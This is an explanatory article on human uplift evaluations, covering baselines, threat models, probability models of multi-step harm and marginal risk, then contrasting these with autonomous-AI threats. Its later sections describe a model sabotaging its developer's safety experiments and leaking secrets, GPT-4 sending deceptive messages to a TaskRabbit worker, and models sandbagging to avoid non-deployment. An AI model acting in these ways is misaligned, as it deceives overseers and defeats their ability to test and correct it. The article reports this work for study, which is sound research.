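# Human uplift evaluations: testing whether an AI model that cannot do serious harm alone can do it through the people who use it

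## What these evaluations ask

A human uplift evaluation measures how much more a person can do with an AI model than without it. AI companies, government institutes and universities run these tests, mostly on chatbots. In AI safety, the purpose is usually to find out whether a model could help someone cause serious harm. The best-developed examples are in biology. Volunteers attempt a task on paper, at a computer or in a laboratory. Some can consult a model, while the rest have only the resources they would otherwise have had, and the researchers compare the two groups' results.

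A chatbot cannot handle a test tube, buy equipment or see that a sample has gone bad, but someone in a laboratory can do all of that and also ask the chatbot questions. Early sceptics thought the chatbot would not change what this person achieves, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, because a model could only provide what a search engine would find anyway. Jasper Götting, a researcher at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, told the outlet that asking one question and having the scattered information pulled together is very different from hunting for the pieces and probably failing. Both views are guesses about what people would have managed without the model, so testing them requires comparing people who have the model with people who don't.

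### Uplift, baseline and threat model

Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with a model than with the tools they would otherwise have. What people achieve without the model is the baseline. Since nobody can attempt the same task fresh both with and without the model, researchers generally compare groups. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, they often give one group AI tools and leave the other with basic internet access.

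*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study by an Amazon team and outside specialists on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, counts only the gain over a baseline of public tools such as ordinary search and open literature. A model's answer can be accurate, detailed and alarming but provide no uplift if the control group found the same material online.

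Uplift evaluations also give participants a different role. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that most safety tests with human participants use them as outside judges. Google, for instance, asked experts whether two of its Gemini systems could accurately answer 50 adversarial questions about weapons. In an uplift evaluation, researchers assess the participants' own performance. Some of these studies find no improvement, so *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 practitioners experienced in such studies, calls the term "human uplift study" a misnomer.

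An uplift figure means little until researchers state whose uplift they measured. According to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), uplift is hard to measure without further specification, and the concept becomes clearer once researchers describe an actor with motives and resources. The full description, which safety researchers call a threat model, sets out a path to harm: who acts, with what aim, through which steps and with what result.

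In most biology trials the actor is a novice, a person with little or no training in the tested field, but each study sets its own limit. For their biological scenarios, Gupta and colleagues required at least one college-level course in a relevant life science and excluded anyone with a degree in the subject. They set no minimum for nuclear scenarios. A student halfway through a biology degree counts as a novice in their study but would not in some others, so two trials of "novices" may have tested rather different people.

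Expert uplift is the gain that trained people or well-resourced teams get from using a model. Some specialists consider this the more immediate worry. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London told The Guardian that AI in such hands amplifies existing expertise rather than replacing it, as reported in Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*.

Training matters here because laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and cannot easily pass on in text. This is probably the best reason to think that a system that produces text adds little to laboratory work. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak disagree in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, and they draw on some 60 years of collective laboratory experience at SecureBio to warn biosecurity professionals against relying on inexperience for protection. The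 disagreement is one reason to keep wet-lab trials, which involve physical work, separate from *in silico* trials, which take place wholly on a computer and hardly test manual skill.

Researchers also have to choose which version of a model to give the volunteers. Commercial models have safeguards, such as trained refusals and filters, that stop them from giving harmful help. In many uplift trials, researchers switch some of these off to learn what the model could contribute if it did not refuse. For the same reason, they work on elicitation, which means using good questions, tools and practice to get a model to show its full ability.

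### The person as the missing part

In an uplift evaluation, the harm depends on a human who supplies what the model lacks, which may be intent, hands, money or judgement. This role is almost the opposite of what engineers usually mean by a "human in the loop", which is a supervisor who keeps an automated system safe by watching it, approving its decisions and switching it off if necessary. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues recognised this possibility early, observing in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) that a user, or other people for hire, can supply capabilities that a model is missing.

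The two senses are easy to confuse, which matters for policy. Requiring a person to approve everything an AI system does gives some protection against a system that misbehaves, but none against a user who wants the harmful result and would approve each step.

These threat models concern ordinary harms by known routes and assume nothing superhuman. People have long attempted mass poisonings, fraud and computer break-ins without AI. The cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. According to Transformer, such attacks have stayed rare mostly because few people want to commit them and those few seldom have the skill. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, fears that an AI model will give those people the skill they lack. Steph Batalis of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology stresses the role of motive, noting that the United States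 alone produces nearly 10,000 new PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences each year, yet attacks remain extremely rare. Having the skill therefore does not seem to make people want to attack. Uplift trials can test how much skill a model adds, but they provide almost no evidence about how many people want to cause harm.

### Three ways that harm can pass through a person

Most discussion concerns a malicious user, who already intends harm and asks the model for explanations, plans or help when something goes wrong. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment quoted in ASIS International's *2026 international safety report*, states that "AI systems can lower existing expertise barriers, allowing more actors to cause harm." Real cases are hard to interpret. Digi24 describes an alleged plot that Indian police investigated in 2025, in which a doctor and others are said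 to have consulted chatbots and AI search tools. It is unclear whether the answers helped them, and it is difficult to see how anyone could tell without a baseline for what they could have done unaided.

A misled user means well but gets wrong or hazardous advice from a model and acts on it. Models can coach people through a problem, but they are also frequently wrong and may even leave a novice less capable than before, according to the UK AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024). In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found from the transcripts of a 2025 laboratory trial that participants often received incorrect advice from the models they consulted. The result there was a failed exercise, but wrong advice about medicines or household chemicals could cause an injury. Official summaries tend to treat this problem separately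 from malicious use. For example, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* lists misleading information as a malfunction.

The separation makes sense because a model's wrong answers generally make malicious users less dangerous, but they are what harms misled users. A developer who makes a model more accurate therefore reduces the risk to misled users and may increase the risk from malicious ones.

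In the remaining case, the model gets a person to do a step for it, and the helper may have no idea what the step is for. In the best-known example, a safety test, the non-profit Alignment Research Center used OpenAI's GPT-4 before its wider release to generate deceptive messages for a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for odd jobs. Shevlane and colleagues cite the episode as an example of how an evaluation may itself cause harm. The helper does not intend the harm, so the intent must come from a malicious user directing the model or from the model itself. If it comes from the model, the threat model is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers and users did not choose and people cannot stop it.

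Uplift trials test malicious users more often than misled ones. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies with the practitioners they interviewed, and seven aimed, at least in part, to assess worst-case misuse by an attacker. The 16 covered subjects from biology to software engineering and medicine. They were found through personal referrals, so they are not a complete list, but the field is small enough that they may be a fair part of it. Researchers study misled users mainly by testing a model's accuracy. Shevlane and colleagues left incompetent models out of their proposal because, they argued, existing evaluations were already suited to testing such models.

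No trial recruits real attackers. The volunteers are harmless people following instructions, and Gupta and colleagues gave each of theirs a written persona with a life history and motives. The experimenters supply the intent and measure ability.

### What "not highly capable" means in late 2026

These evaluations assume that the model cannot carry out the catastrophe by itself. A few years ago this was obvious, because models were weak at nearly everything relevant. The UK AI Safety Institute found that model accuracy on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5 per cent in 2021 to 60 per cent in 2023.

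The same body, now called the UK AI Security Institute, has kept testing models, and they can no longer be described as weak in general. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025. People with doctorates or equivalent experience score 38 per cent on a private set of open-ended biology questions and 48 per cent on a chemistry set. Models passed the biology experts in 2024 and have since exceeded the expert baseline by up to 60 per cent. The best models are up to 90 per cent better than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Models have improved further since then, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held back the 2025 volunteers.

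The remaining assumption is narrower. For a given harm, at least one necessary step still needs a person, even if the model is better than a specialist at the other steps. In the institute's tests, the models struggled even with some work that needs no hands. They could find the right DNA sequences in online databases but had trouble completing a design from start to finish, for example joining the parts in the wrong order. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, there is also no public evidence that an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools) has started a biological-weapons project on its own or run unsupervised experiments to make a dangerous biological agent. This lack of public evidence doesn't show that AI agents are unable to do these things, but people outside the laboratories and governments have little else to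 go on.

The assumption also has to be checked separately for each domain. It looks most reliable where the harm needs physical work, and much less reliable in computing. In 2025 the institute tested the first model able to complete cyber tasks that typically require more than ten years of human experience, and it estimates that the length of the cyber tasks models can finish unaided doubles roughly every eight months.

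Companies already take precautions in case a model that cannot do serious harm alone could help a person do it. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, several companies released models with heightened safeguards in 2025 after they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Developers commonly tie such safeguards to a capability threshold, a level of ability, defined in advance, at which stronger protections are required.

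### The proposals and the classroom exercise of 2023

The general programme dates from May 2023, when Shevlane and 20 co-authors, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research centres, proposed that developers test models for extreme risks, meaning harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They wanted developers to test separately whether a model has dangerous capabilities and whether it tends to use them harmfully. Their list of nine capabilities ran from cyber-offence to self-proliferation, and the entry on weapons included a model that could build a weapon "with human assistance" or give workable instructions. As a rule of thumb, they suggested treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned. Uplift trials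 use the first of these assumptions, that someone misuses the model.

The first classroom exercise on chatbots and pandemic agents came a month later. In *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) described a session at MIT in which non-scientists, none with graduate training in the sciences, had an hour to find out whether chatbots would help a layperson cause a pandemic. They worked in three groups of three to four, each with one computer and access to GPT-4 and other chatbots. By the end, the chatbots had pointed all the groups to known pandemic threats and outlined how people might obtain them. Soice and colleagues concluded that models would make pandemic-class agents widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identified them, but conceded that the chatbots available at the time could not guide a non-expert to reliably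 cause a pandemic.

The exercise could not support such a strong conclusion. Its authors acknowledged that it was qualitative, with no pre-registration and no detailed records. The students had already heard experts lecture on biological risk, so they had some idea what to ask, and they could use search engines on their own devices throughout. The main problem was that there was no control group, as Gupta and colleagues note, so nobody knows how far a fourth group would have got in the same hour with only a search engine. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), from the same month, treats it as an open question whether the models of the time taught such subjects any better than search engines did.

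By February 2024, the UK AI Safety Institute defined human uplift evaluations as assessing how bad actors might use advanced AI for harmful tasks "compared to the use of existing tools such as internet search", and listed them separately from evaluations of AI agents. In the same document, the institute reports a study with the security firm Trail of Bits on whether models help novices carry out cyber attacks, but acknowledges that the findings rest on expert judgement, with no baseline of people working without a model.

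## How a model that fails alone can still add to harm

The British institute's comparison can take the form of a formula. For a given person and a given task, uplift is

P(success | person + model) − P(success | person + baseline tools)

where P is a probability and the upright bar means "given". Many researchers divide the first probability by the second instead of subtracting, and the two calculations can leave opposite impressions of the same model. Suppose that a model raises a novice's chance of finishing a task from 1 to 4 per cent and a trained technician's chance from 40 to 70 per cent. Going by the ratio, it helps the novice far more, since it multiplies the novice's chance by 4 and the technician's by only 1.75. But among a hundred novices it produces three extra successes, and among a hundred technicians it produces thirty.

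Vaccaro and colleagues recommend the ratio as the main measure, partly because it has no units and so can be compared across tasks scored in different ways. Such comparisons seem less reliable than they suggest. The published ratios they collected run from 0.94 (slightly worse with the model) to 2.5, and most compare marks for written plans. Someone whose plan earns twice the marks does not necessarily have twice the chance of carrying it out.

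The ratio also has no finite value when nobody in the control group succeeds, because the calculation then divides by zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a "novel-capability flag", a sign that the model lets people do something they could not do at all before, and want such cases to get the closest scrutiny. This is reasonable if the success rate without the model really is zero, but a small trial can't establish that. If nobody in a control group of ten succeeds and one person in a model group of ten does, the ratio is infinite, but the difference could easily be due to luck.

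### A project as a chain of steps

Serious harm usually takes several steps. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a set of draft guidelines for developers, describes a "chain of tasks" in which a model helps with only some of the links. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, had already used a simple chain of this kind to study biological attacks. If every step has to work and the steps are independent, the chance of finishing is the product of the chances at each step:

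P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here is an invented project with five steps. The model helps with the second and third and makes no difference to the others.

| Step | Person with baseline tools | Person with the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Whole project | 1.2% | 3.84% |

The model can't do the last two steps, perhaps because they have to be done by hand. A test of the model alone on the whole project would therefore give a score of zero, however well it did on the first three steps. But a person is 3.2 times as likely to finish the project with the model as without it.

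The ratio of 3.2 comes entirely from the two steps that the model improves (1.6 times at one and 2 times at the other), because the other steps appear in both products and cancel out. The difference of 2.64 percentage points depends on every step. If steps 4 and 5 were certain to work, the ratio would still be 3.2, but the difference would be 26.4 points. This affects how to interpret trials, because they seldom cover a whole project. In a trial of steps 2 and 3 alone, success would rise from 15 to 48 per cent. The ratio would be the same for the full project, as long as the model has no effect on the other steps, but a reader who took the 33-point gain as the increase in the full project's chance of success would overstate that increase more than twelvefold.

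The unaided steps also cap the person's chance of success. Even if the model made steps 2 and 3 certain, the person would finish only 8 per cent of the time. If the person has no chance at step 4, both products are zero, so there is no uplift however much the model helps with steps 2 and 3.

Walsh (2024), in *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI*, used data from a real trial to estimate the risk from such a chain of steps. OpenAI gave 100 people five written tasks that roughly matched the stages of a biological attack. Half had only the internet, and half also had a chatbot. Experts marked the accuracy of the answers out of ten. Walsh used the marks as stand-ins for the chance of success at each step, drew from them at random 10,000 times, multiplied the results and assumed a notional 100,000 deaths if the whole plan worked. The expected toll was 500 deaths without the chatbot and 1,700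 with it.

OpenAI had found no statistically significant difference between the groups. The two results are compatible, because a gain of about 28 per cent at each of five steps multiplies the product by 3.4. Gains too small for a trial to distinguish from chance can therefore compound into a large effect. But chance differences compound in the same way, so the 1,200 extra deaths may be due to chance alone. Walsh presents the calculation as an exercise and acknowledges that developing a plan is different from executing it.

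### Where the multiplication goes wrong

Multiplying gives the right answer only if each figure is the chance that a person passes a step, given that the same person has passed all the earlier ones. Multiplying population averages can give a result that is much too low, because people who are good at one step tend to be good at the next. If half the people in a population have a 0.9 chance at each of two steps and the other half have a 0.1 chance, 41 per cent will finish, nearly all of them from the capable half. The average chance at each step is 0.5, so multiplying the averages gives only 25 per cent.

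People can also retry a step they fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, someone who can make k independent attempts has a 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ chance of completing the step. With three attempts at step 4 of the invented project, the chance of completing that step rises from 0.2 to about 0.49. The ratio between overall success with and without the model stays at 3.2, but the difference grows from 2.6 to 6.4 percentage points, so persistence at a step the model can't help with makes the model's help at other steps more dangerous.

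If the person instead gets three attempts at steps 2 and 3, they get through those steps fairly often without the model, and the ratio for the project falls from 3.2 to about 1.6. For a patient person, the model mainly reduces the number of failures at those steps. How far this applies in practice depends on the work, because retrying a written plan takes an evening, whereas a failed physical step may use up money and materials that are hard to replace.

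A team can give each step to whoever is best at it. A model that is as good as a trained chemist adds little to a group that has a chemist and a lot to a group that doesn't, so results from volunteers who work alone may be a poor guide to either group. A person with a 0.2 chance of making a component may also have a near-certain chance of buying it from a supplier. The obstacles are then the price and the supplier's checks, which uplift trials don't normally measure. The U.S. AI Safety Institute acknowledges that controls on physical materials may affect the real risk more than anything about the model.

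### Physical bottlenecks and the number of people who try

In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera expects unskilled people to fail at the physical work. If each of seven steps has a 50 per cent chance of success, the chance of completing them all is less than 1 per cent, and Olvera argues that the odds stay extremely low even if a chatbot helps with some of them. Chatbots are useful for research and planning, but most of the remaining work depends on tacit knowledge, working equipment and materials that spoil. People working in secret also can't call a repair technician and have nobody around to notice an odd result. Olvera cites a laboratory trial in which chatbots improved novices' results on individual tasks but made no meaningful difference to the whole workflow.

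This is a convincing argument about total probability, but it doesn't show that the uplift is small. If a model raised the chance of success at each of three of Olvera's seven steps from 50 to 90 per cent, the chance of finishing would rise from 0.8 to 4.6 per cent. That is still very low, but it is nearly six times what it was. Whether the increase matters depends on how much damage one success would do and how many people try.

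It also isn't settled which steps a model can help with. Jasper Götting told Transformer that the operational side of weapons development, outside the laboratory, is less well understood. The article suggests that models might already help there, since they are good at logistics in some other fields. Most evaluations of biological risk test guidance on laboratory work, so they will miss any help models give with other steps.

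The main reply to the bottleneck argument is that low odds for each person are less reassuring when many people try. Dario Amodei, in the essay that Transformer quotes, fears that many people may lack only the skill. If ten people attempt the invented project at 1.2 per cent each, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 11 per cent. If a model raises each person's chance to 3.84 per cent and also leads another forty to try, that chance is about 86 per cent. The expected number of successes rises 16-fold, and the fivefold increase in people contributes more to this than the 3.2-fold increase in each person's chance.

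Nobody has good figures for the size of the real crowd or how better tools would change it. The extra forty might well be less able than the first ten, which would lower the average chance of success. Some might otherwise have used guns. Transformer raises this possibility but leaves it open, noting that the typical American mass shooter has no particular expertise or resources. If such people switched weapons, the number of attackers would stay the same, but there would be more attempts at biological attacks.

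### What each actor still lacks

A bottleneck for one person may be no obstacle to another. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, illustrates this with a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. Its height represents how hard that point is to reach, not how bad the harm would be. The ladder is whatever the actor can use to get there, such as expertise, money, materials and staff. Each actor starts with some rungs, and a model adds others. Carter Musheno, who wrote the guide, argues that the rungs still missing matter as much as the ones the model supplies.

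A model might explain uranium enrichment to an ordinary person, who would still have no centrifuges, fissile material or specialised facilities. A state with trained scientists and a civilian nuclear industry already has many of the necessary resources, so the same technical help could bring it appreciably closer to a weapon. Because the danger depends on who uses the model, the guide recommends separate tests of what novices, experts, organisations and states can accomplish with and without it.

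If one step in the chain has no chance of success, there is no uplift, but a person who gains two rungs on the ladder is closer to the gate even if they can't reach it. The chain is the better guide to whether harm is more likely today, while the ladder better shows what would follow if the person found the missing piece. Someone stuck at step 4 of the invented project gains nothing from the model for now. If a supplier later offered that step at the chance given in the table, the person's overall chance would rise from zero to 3.84 per cent with the model, compared with 1.2 per cent without it.

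The number of steps also affects who is likely to succeed. If experts have a 0.9 chance of completing each step and novices a 0.3 chance, an expert is three times as likely as a novice to complete one step, 27 times as likely to complete three and about 59,000 times as likely to complete ten. With a thousand novices trying for every expert, a successful ten-step attack would almost certainly be an expert's work, but a successful three-step attack would probably be a novice's. *Who Should We Fear More* reaches the same general result with a more realistic spread of abilities. Powerful actors are the likely culprits even though weaker ones far outnumber them, but weaker actors can quickly become the more likely culprits as the number of necessary steps falls.

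A model that takes over a step completely might therefore help novices more than one that makes every step slightly easier. Walsh assumed in 2024 that people would face the same steps with and without AI, because the tools of the time could not reliably take over any of them. That assumption no longer fits computing well, where CSIS describes models carrying out much of a cyber attack autonomously.

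### More attempts, higher success, worse outcomes, less time

So far the gain has mostly been a better chance that one attempt succeeds. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, split the yearly damage from a type of cyber attack into four factors:

expected harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × harm per success

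A model that raised each of the four factors by half would make the expected harm about five times as large, though no single change would look alarming by itself. Across nine attack scenarios, Murray and colleagues found that no single factor played the key role. They took their figures from estimates by human experts and by AI models standing in for experts, and they advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

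The first two factors both lead to more attempts, because new people may start or the same people may attack more often when each attempt takes less effort. Murray and colleagues call an increase in the number of attacks "volume uplift" and a higher chance of success "efficacy uplift". An uplift trial can measure efficacy uplift fairly directly but not volume uplift, since the researchers decide how many volunteers take part and how often they try.

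Worse outcomes are harder to assess. In cyber attacks, a model might let criminals attack larger and better-defended victims. In biology, the common fear is that AI tools could design something worse than nature has produced. Walsh recommends assuming, until someone shows otherwise, that AI-assisted and conventional engineering can reach outcomes of similar severity, because enough rounds of conventional work could in theory arrive at the same design. But that may take an enormous number of rounds, and an outcome that is possible only in theory is a poor baseline. Severity also interacts with the other factors. A more harmful agent may be harder to obtain, which lowers the chance of success, and a more severe outbreak may provoke a stronger public-health response.

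Time enters the formula only indirectly, through the number of attempts that fit into a year and the chance of finishing before the money runs out or the police arrive. Its effect is hard to measure fairly. For example, Walsh describes a benign engineering study in which a machine-learning method gave a nearly 29-fold improvement over a traditional one. The researchers had spent more than 12 months developing the machine-learning method, and they didn't test what further rounds of traditional work would have achieved in that time.

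### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds over some baseline. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues applied the idea to models that anyone can download. Like Gupta and colleagues, they discount information that is already public.

Comparing the model with no tools would overstate its effect by including help that people can already get from the internet. Suppose a person with no tools has a 0.1 chance at step 2 of the invented project, the internet raises it to 0.5, and the model raises it to 0.8. The model appears to multiply the chance by eight compared with no tools, but it multiplies it by 1.6 compared with the internet. Only this smaller increase would disappear if the developer withdrew the model.

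Kapoor and colleagues ask analysts to do more than compare information. An analyst should identify the threat, describe the existing risk and defences, give evidence of the added risk, consider how easily society could defend against it, and state the assumptions. They checked seven earlier studies against this list and found six incomplete. Those six are not necessarily wrong, but they could not show by themselves that the models added risk.

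The results vary widely by subject. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the models too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, which the models had made much easier for non-experts to produce. Such judgements can become outdated quickly. By 2026, CSIS was describing models that find and exploit software flaws faster and on a larger scale than teams of human experts can.

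The idea of judging a model by the risk it adds beyond existing tools now has wide support. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from an industry body, describes developers' safety frameworks as especially valuable where a model creates heightened marginal risk, rather than just offering an equally effective alternative to existing tools. It is less clear what counts as an existing tool. Under the U.S. AI Safety Institute's guidelines, developers should account for alternatives already available to attackers, including existing AI models.

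The baseline can rise with each new release. Suppose each of six successive releases makes a person 1.2 times as likely to finish the invented project as the release before. Every developer can truthfully report a modest increase, yet the chance of success has risen from 1.2 to about 3.6 per cent, and no developer reports that it has tripled. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most risk-enabling models already available. It warns that under the post-AI baseline, each model may look safe enough while the total risk becomes unacceptable. It also finds that developers are inconsistent in specifying which baseline they use.

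The LessWrong forum post *marginal risk is bs* adds that a developer can make any increase in risk look acceptable by splitting it into smaller steps without slowing overall progress. If ten companies each add 1 per cent in a month, the total still rises by about 10 per cent. A developer's added risk can also look small when the danger is already high. A comment under the post uses the example of three developers, each with an independent 80 per cent risk of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 99.2 per cent with all three developers and 96 per cent with any two, so each can claim to add only 3.2 percentage points.

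There is still a reason to include other models in the baseline. If an attacker can already get an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, withholding a new one may not prevent much harm. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, considers marginal risk a sensible approach in general and notes that it is usually easier to measure than absolute risk, the total amount of risk. But it also reports that some companies' safety frameworks now let them reduce their protections if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. One careless release can then lead other companies to weaken their protections. If the model is downloadable, this is hard to undo because the developer can't recall the copies.

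For a decision about one release, the relevant comparison is with what attackers could use if the developer held the model back. Measuring whether AI as a whole has made an attack easier requires a baseline without AI, which is becoming harder to recreate. Transformer points out that web searches now come with AI-written overviews, so a control group with ordinary internet access may also be getting help from a model.

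## How this differs from threat models in which the AI acts on its own

The threats covered so far all involve a person who wants to cause harm and does at least some of the work. Much of the writing on AI safety is instead about existential risk from AI systems that act on their own. An existential risk is a danger that could kill everyone or leave humanity permanently unable to recover. One way AI might cause such a catastrophe is through loss of control, in which people cannot stop a system pursuing aims nobody chose for it.

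Companies often discuss both threat models in the same report, so readers can easily mistake a result about one for evidence about the other. The two threat models call for different decisions on almost every part of a test's design.

| | Harm through a person with AI help | Harm by an AI system acting on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Whose aim drives the harm | The user's | Usually the system's own, though a person may set it going |
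| Abilities that matter | Useful advice, such as explaining a method or spotting a mistake | Long independent work, planning and concealment |
| What the person does | Supplies a missing part | Checks the system, and may be deceived |
| Evidence that would rule the risk out | People do no better with the model than without it, even though the model is doing its best | The system fails at the harmful task even at full effort, has no such aim, or could not get past the people watching it |
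| Main protections | Refusals, filters, checks on users, control of materials | Training for the right aims, monitoring, limits on what the system can reach |

### A model that sabotages its own developer

In *Catastrophic sabotage as a major threat model for human-level AI systems* (2024), Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, describes how a model might act on its own aims. He is writing about models roughly as capable as people, well beyond those of 2024 but not superintelligent. He expects most of the direct risk of an AI takeover to come from more intelligent systems than these, but he thinks the decisive mistake may happen earlier, around the time AI systems start doing most AI safety research.

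In one of his scenarios, a fictional company uses a model that has acquired bad aims to run experiments, some of which test whether it has such aims. Employees approve every action, but the model slants the results, and the employees attribute the errors they catch to ordinary mistakes. In the other scenario, a model working inside a government persuades officials to give it secrets and then leaks them. People approve each step of the leak without realising what it is for.

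To carry out sabotage on its own, a model would have to understand its own situation, make a good plan, follow it across many separate copies of itself, and judge how much it could do without arousing suspicion. It needs none of these abilities to help a novice work out why an experiment failed, so a model could be an excellent laboratory tutor even if it were hopeless at sabotage.

The employees in these scenarios supervise the AI, and its plan works only if they fail to notice it. Greater skill makes employees harder to deceive, which makes the harm less likely, but it makes attackers more likely to cause harm.

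Hubinger also sketches the hardest test he can think of, a war game in which the model tries to get a badly misaligned system past a simulated company's safety checks. An umpire decides whether the model has won. The difficulty is about right if most unprepared human teams lose but at least some well-prepared ones win. An uplift trial doesn't need an opponent for the model to outwit.

A comment under the essay objects that people would probably notice attempted sabotage and then be on their guard. Hubinger partly accepts this, and thinks a company could probably recover from any single act of sabotage if evidence of it emerged. The objection is much weaker if the sabotage damages the experiments that were supposed to provide that evidence.

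### When a person gives the order and the AI does the work

The harmful aim and the work of carrying it out can also come from different parties. A 2024 protocol for testing autonomy, which AI developers can adapt for their own models, covers systems that could carry out a serious harmful task from start to finish, alone or by hiring or manipulating people, regardless of whose idea the task was. This threat model includes both a stolen model that follows a thief's orders to do damage and a system with harmful aims of its own.

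The protocol leaves out models whose advice enables more people to cause an engineered pandemic. It treats this as a serious danger that needs separate tests.

Its scoring method shows why. The protocol sorts tasks into levels by how long they take a person. Level 0 tasks take 1 to 4 minutes, and each level after that takes four times as long as the one before, up to 64 to 256 hours at level 6. Evaluators work out the model's average success rate at each level, add the rates together to get a total L, and convert it into a time horizon:

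H = 4ᴸ / 60 hours

A model with success rates of 1, 0.94, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 at levels 0 to 4 has a total of 3.34 and a horizon of about 1.7 hours. The protocol sets a very cautious floor of one hour, and treats a model with a shorter horizon as unlikely to pose more than a 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe by acting autonomously. But a model below that floor might still answer, in a few seconds, a question that had held someone up for a month.

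The floor has little practical use now. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, with the right tools, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems without a person guiding each step.

### Different protections

Refusals can stop a malicious user from getting help, but they don't protect against a system whose own aim is harmful, because there is no request to refuse. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes alignment (making the model pursue the aims its developers intend) as the main way to prevent misbehaviour by the model itself, with monitoring as an extra safeguard.

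Hubinger would let a company widely use a model capable of catastrophic sabotage only after a strong argument that the model is aligned, that it couldn't manipulate an important organisation, or that people would find out if it did. Until then, employees could study the model but not use it for their daily work. One commenter called these restrictions far too burdensome and suggested treating the model like an outside contractor. Another replied that the company could lift the restrictions once it had made its argument, so the disagreement is partly about how hard that argument would be to make.

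Some protections help with both threat models. Isolating a system from the internet, for instance, limits both a malicious user and a misaligned model. Alignment alone does not prevent misuse, because a model that has no agenda of its own and faithfully does whatever its user asks would also help a malicious user. Developers therefore also have to train the model to refuse some requests.

### Cannot or will not

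An uplift trial compares people, but its result also depends on whether the model helps them as well as it can. If volunteers with a model do no better than the control group, the model may be unable to help much with the task, or it may have deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. If sandbagging is a real possibility, a poor result is no longer good evidence that the model can't help.

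Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose that before a test there is a 30 per cent chance that a model has some dangerous ability. If it has the ability and tries, the test will reveal it 95 per cent of the time, and a model without the ability always does poorly. After a poor result, the chance that the model has the ability falls to about 2 per cent. If there is also a 10 per cent chance that a capable model would hold back, it falls only to about 6 per cent, and if the chance of holding back is 50 per cent, only to about 18 per cent.

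A bigger trial doesn't solve this, because extra volunteers reduce the role of luck but don't affect the model's willingness. In the one-in-ten case, even a test that always detected a willing model's ability would leave a chance of about 4 per cent.

A model that holds back can only lower the measured uplift, because it can't fake useful help that it is unable to give. If a well-run trial finds large uplift, the result stands whether or not the model was holding back, though the true figure may be higher.

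Evaluators already correct for cases where a model openly withholds answers. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. The experts' most common answers to these questions score 80 per cent. Astra scored 63 per cent, but it had refused many of the questions or deliberately given incomplete answers. When OpenAI counted all of those as correct, the score rose to 90 per cent. The higher figure is an upper bound, since Astra may not have known the answers it withheld. OpenAI could calculate it only because refusals are visible, whereas a deliberately wrong answer looks like any other wrong answer.

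### The evidence on sandbagging

In most experiments on sandbagging, researchers tell or train the model to underperform. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a sceptical review of research on AI "scheming", describes one in which researchers told the model to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might provide dangerous information. In another, researchers told a model that it would not be deployed if it got more than half its answers right. It did worse than it otherwise would have, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to. These experiments show that models can underperform when given a reason, but it is much less clear that a model would come up with the reason by itself.

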